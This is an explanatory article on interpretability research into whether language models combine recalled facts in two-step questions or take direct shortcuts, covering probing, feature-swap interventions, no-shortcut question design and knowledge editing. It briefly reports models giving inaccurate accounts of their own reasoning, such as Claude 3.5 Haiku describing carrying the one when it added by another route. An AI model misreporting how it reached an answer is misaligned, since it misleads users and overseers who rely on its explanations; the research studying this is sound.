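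Much of this research uses factual questions with two steps, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* came from. The director was Ingmar Bergman, who was Swedish. The intermediate answer, here Bergman, is the *bridge*. A model could arrive at "Sweden" in at least three ways:

- It recalls that Bergman directed *Persona*, and then that Bergman was Swedish.
- It recalls a direct link between *Persona* and a Swedish director, because it learned from text that mentions both.
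- It has learned that *Persona* is a Swedish film and assumes that the director came from the same country.

The third route fails for *Brokeback Mountain*, an American film whose director, Ang Lee, comes from Taiwan. The first two still agree, since plenty of articles about the film mention where Lee comes from. To separate those two, a tester has to look inside the model or find questions for which no direct link could exist. (A model that can write out its reasoning may simply name the director first, so these experiments usually make it answer immediately.)

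### Finding the director

In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) gave four open models two-step questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and looked for the bridge in the models' activations. Earlier work had found that models tend to compute the bridge in early layers, at the last token of the first name in the question, such as the film's title. Bhan and colleagues took the activations from there and used Patchscopes, a method that inserts them into another prompt and has the model put them into words. They counted the bridge as found if the resulting text mentioned it.

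| Model | Correct answers | Bridge found when the answer was right | Bridge found when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.1% | 48.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.6% | 58.5% | 44.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22.3% | 64.9% | 46.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.2% | 52.9% | 29.6% |

Even behind correct answers, they found the bridge only 48–65% of the time. They suggest that the models may have reached the other correct answers through direct links or some other route. That is possible, but the method could also have missed bridges that were there. If it never reports a bridge that is absent, then

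share found = share present × detection rate

If the detection rate were 80%, the bridge would have been present for 81% of Gemma 2 27B's correct answers. If the rate were 65%, it would have been present for nearly all of them.

The detection rate here is unknown, and for some methods it is very low. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reports a test of the *logit lens*, which converts a layer's activations into probabilities for words, on 1,302 facts that the model Qwen2.5-7B could answer. Where the text stated the entity in question, the logit lens ranked it among the ten most likely words for 78% of the facts, but at the bridge it did so for at most 0.1%. A researcher who relied on this tool could easily conclude that the model never works out the bridge.

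The last column of the table shows the opposite problem, that a bridge can be present without helping. The figures imply that Gemma 2 2B was right on 7.2% of the questions where Bhan and colleagues found the bridge and 7.0% of those where they didn't. For Gemma 2 27B, the difference was larger (28% and 16%). *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites other studies in which models retrieved the correct bridge but their later layers often didn't use it.

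Asking a model how it got its answer doesn't settle the matter either. When the models answered correctly, their explanations named the right bridge 58–78% of the time, more often than Bhan and colleagues found it in the activations. In one case, the explanation named the linguist Morris Halle, while the activations pointed to Noam Chomsky. Some other explanations may also have named a bridge the model never used.

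### Swapping Texas for California

To find out whether a model uses the bridge, researchers have to change the bridge and see what happens to the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a *replacement model*, which imitates the original using 30 million *features*, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They then traced which features influenced which others when the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

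In the replacement model, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To check this in the original model, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, and the answer changed to Sacramento. If the model had relied only on a direct link from Dallas to Austin, swapping the state features should not have changed the answer.

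Lindsey and colleagues also found direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route "coexists alongside" a shortcut. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), omits the direct connections and describes the model as combining facts instead of repeating a memorised answer. The longer paper is more reliable here. Almost every prompt the researchers examined involved several routes at once, so asking whether a model composed the facts or took the shortcut may wrongly assume that it did only one.

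Interventions are also harder to interpret when a model has several routes to the same answer. If either the two-step route or the direct link were enough to produce "Austin", blocking one at a time would not change the answer, and a researcher might conclude that neither mattered. The swap to California avoids this problem because it makes the two routes lead to different answers, but it shows only that the two-step route can determine the answer when researchers artificially strengthen the California features. How much each route contributed to the original answer remains unclear.

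Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes. The replacement model also leaves part of the original computation unexplained, including how the original model selects which earlier words to use. So if a search of this kind finds no shortcut, that is only weak evidence that there is none.

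### Questions with no direct link

Testers can avoid some of these difficulties by choosing questions for which the training text is unlikely to contain a direct link, though this is harder than it sounds. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born could guess the correct answer, the United States, from her nationality, even though few texts mention both Johansson and the host of the 1984 Olympics.

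In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built chains of facts from Wikidata. They removed any chain that directly linked entities meant to be more than one step apart, or in which one entity's name gave away a later one. They tested each model only on questions whose individual facts it could recall correctly. With reasoning turned off, versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron correctly answered 37–64% of the two-step questions from memory, but at most 12% of those with four or more steps.

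The same models answered every two-step question correctly when the prompt stated the facts, using invented names and mixed with 16 similar chains. So they can combine two facts, but they do it much less reliably when they have to recall the facts themselves. Some of the 37–64% may still be direct recall, because two entities can appear together in text without being linked in Wikidata.

Unusual questions reduce that risk. Redwood Research asked, for example, which element's atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died (86, so radon), a connection hardly anyone has a reason to write down. In results from January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions without written reasoning, while Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. These scores are good evidence that the models composed facts, and getting them did not require examining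 the models' internal workings.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, after training on made-up facts, failed to combine two made-up facts but could combine a made-up fact with a real one. These successes can't come from a memorised link between question and answer, because one of the facts was invented for the experiment. The failures are harder to interpret, because models may store facts learned in brief extra training differently from those learned in pretraining.

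*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) controls all of the training data. Its small networks learn from sentences about two groups of invented entities, but the two-step sentences cover only one group. A network that has learned to recall one fact and then the next should answer two-step questions about both groups, while one that relies on what the two-step sentences contained should fail on the group they left out. This design can distinguish the two kinds of network by behaviour alone, but nobody can use it on a finished commercial model.

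### Correct letters, wrong word

Internal evidence is more useful when a model fails, because the same wrong answer can have different causes. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), two of whom also worked on the cipher experiments, gave Llama 3 8B similar tasks: counting letters, decoding a cipher and forming acronyms. In one cipher problem, the model correctly wrote down the letters i, n, f, i, d, e and l, which spell "infidel", but replaced the word with a likelier one, "infield", in its answer.

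They then tried two remedies. One was adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt, with slightly different wording for the cipher. The other was *fine-tuning* the model, which means training it a little further on examples of the task. The table shows the results of fine-tuning only the most suitable layer.

| | Counting | Cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
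| Told not to rely on prior knowledge | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| One layer fine-tuned | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The added instruction contains no information about the letters. The model also couldn't have reached 49% on counting just by avoiding popular answers such as multiples of ten, because dozens of other numbers would remain. For counting and acronyms, the model must therefore often have computed something close to the right answer but given a different one. The instruction barely helped with the cipher, so a lack of improvement doesn't show that the information is missing.

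Fine-tuning is weaker evidence because it can also teach a model something new. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by testing only on answers that never appeared in the fine-tuning data. They also fine-tuned the model on two tasks where the prior should matter little, multiplying three-digit numbers and writing out a given number of letters. The gains there were smaller, which suggests that much of the benefit on the other tasks came from reducing the prior's influence. After fine-tuning, counting accuracy no longer peaked at multiples of ten and instead fell as the rows of letters got longer, as it should if the remaining errors come from the difficulty of counting.

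A *probe*, a small network trained to read the answer from the model's activations, was less successful. It did well when the test answers had also appeared in its training, but its accuracy fell to 0% when they were all new. The probe had memorised connections between activations and particular answers, so its good score was better evidence about the probe than about the model. The bad score doesn't show that the model lacked the information either, since other methods found that it had much of it.

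Llama 3 8B is a small model from 2024, and current models may not make these mistakes. The experiment still shows that when a model scores low, internal evidence can help distinguish one that can't count and needs to learn how from one that counts correctly, then reports a rounder number, and may need only a different prompt.

### When the prompt contradicts memory

A recalled fact can also compete with a contradictory statement in the prompt. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this, gave GPT-2 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". All 10,000 prompts used facts that the model recalled correctly when the prompt didn't contradict them. GPT-2 preferred the false statement ("Google") to the true fact ("Apple") in 96% of cases. Pythia, a larger model, did so in 70%.

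Ortu and colleagues traced the competition to *attention heads*, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. Two of GPT-2's 144 heads supplied about 70% of the total push towards the true fact, mostly by attending to "Google" in the prompt and making it less likely, rather than by making "Apple" more likely. When the researchers disabled both heads, the model's rate of true answers fell from 4% to under 1%. When they instead multiplied the heads' attention to the false word by five, the rate rose to 50%. These results are strong evidence that the two heads affect the outcome.

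The finding doesn't fully generalise to other models. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the work and confirmed the main results for GPT-2 and Pythia, but found that the attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B were much less specialised. Researchers who have found the source of a behaviour in one model may have to search for it again in another.

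A way of controlling a model's internal workings that was found on one task may not work on others. Other researchers had found a direction in a model's activations that controls whether it answers from the prompt or from memory. Zhang and colleagues used this direction to steer Llama 3 away from its prior in their own tasks. Accuracy was 9.5% on counting and 3.9% on acronyms, lower than without steering. A remembered fact about the iPhone and a preference for round numbers are both priors, but the same direction evidently doesn't control them both.

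### Whether the route was allowed

Whether the change to GPT-2's attention improved the model depends on what the user wanted. It was an improvement for someone who wants the model to resist false claims in its prompt. But the prompt begins with "Redefine", so the more natural reading is that the user wants the answer "Google", as in a story or a logic puzzle. On that reading, GPT-2 was right 96% of the time before the change, and the change made it worse. The activations are the same on either reading, so they don't show which one the user intended.

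The same is true of the film question. Someone who wants to know where the director of *Persona* came from needs the right country, and direct recall is a perfectly good way to get it. A researcher testing whether a model can combine facts has learned nothing if it recalled the answer directly, so for that purpose direct recall is a shortcut. Evidence from inside the model could establish which route it took, and the two people should still judge that route differently. (The overlap between the internal directions for validity and plausibility is likewise a fault only because the syllogism task excludes plausibility.)

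Each step in a chain of reasoning is itself a memorised link, so it is hard to argue that a single memorised link is less legitimate than a chain regardless of what anyone wants. For example, one step in a two-step answer might be recalling that Bergman directed *Persona*, and nobody would call that a shortcut. But recalling it directly could become one if someone wrote a question that divided this fact into two steps.

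Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimates the rough size of the total, and the other uses a memorised table to get the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. When they asked the model how it got 95, its answer described the standard method of carrying the one. That explanation was wrong, which matters to anyone who relies on such explanations, but the method the model used is fine for someone who only wants the sum.

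### Can the route show where a model will fail?

The best argument for giving mechanisms some weight of their own is that they affect how a model behaves in new situations. Suppose two models give the same answer when asked who the spouse of a country's president is. One recalls the president and then the president's spouse, while the other links the country directly to the spouse. If the country elects a new president and a developer updates that one fact in both models, the first should name the new spouse, but the second will continue to name the old one. On this view, the direct link was a weakness even before the election, whether or not the user cared about it.

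There is some evidence that internal measurements help predict which answers will be wrong after an edit. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, researchers edited individual facts in models and then checked whether the activations at the bridge were closer to those for the new person (or other entity) or the old one. For three editing methods that don't control this directly, the models answered 36–45% of two-step questions correctly when the bridge matched the new entity in most of the layers examined, and 14–24% when it didn't. With another method, LEGIBLE, the bridge matched the new entity in 84% of the layers examined, and accuracy rose to 71%.

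Examining a model's internal workings can also suggest that a mechanism is more general than anyone had thought to test. The feature that helped Claude 3.5 Haiku add numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active when the model processed a table of astronomical measurements and a list of academic references, where the next number depended on such a sum.

But these predictions need behavioural tests to confirm them. An edited model's activations are informative because researchers compared them with its answers and found a relationship. Without that comparison, nobody would know whether a match in most layers was enough. Composition in one setting also doesn't guarantee it in another. The models that combined two stated facts perfectly in Detkov and colleagues' tests did badly when given a list of connections between labelled points. They could name a direct neighbour of a given point at least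 99% of the time, but a point exactly two steps away only 9–40% of the time.

A prediction of failure also matters only if someone will use the model where it fails. The president's spouse will change, so a developer who plans to update the model has a good reason to object to a direct link. But the director of *Persona*, a 1966 film, won't change, and for questions like that the two-step route may even be less reliable. If each step is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, both are right only 81% of the time, so a direct link that is right 95% of the time would serve the user better.
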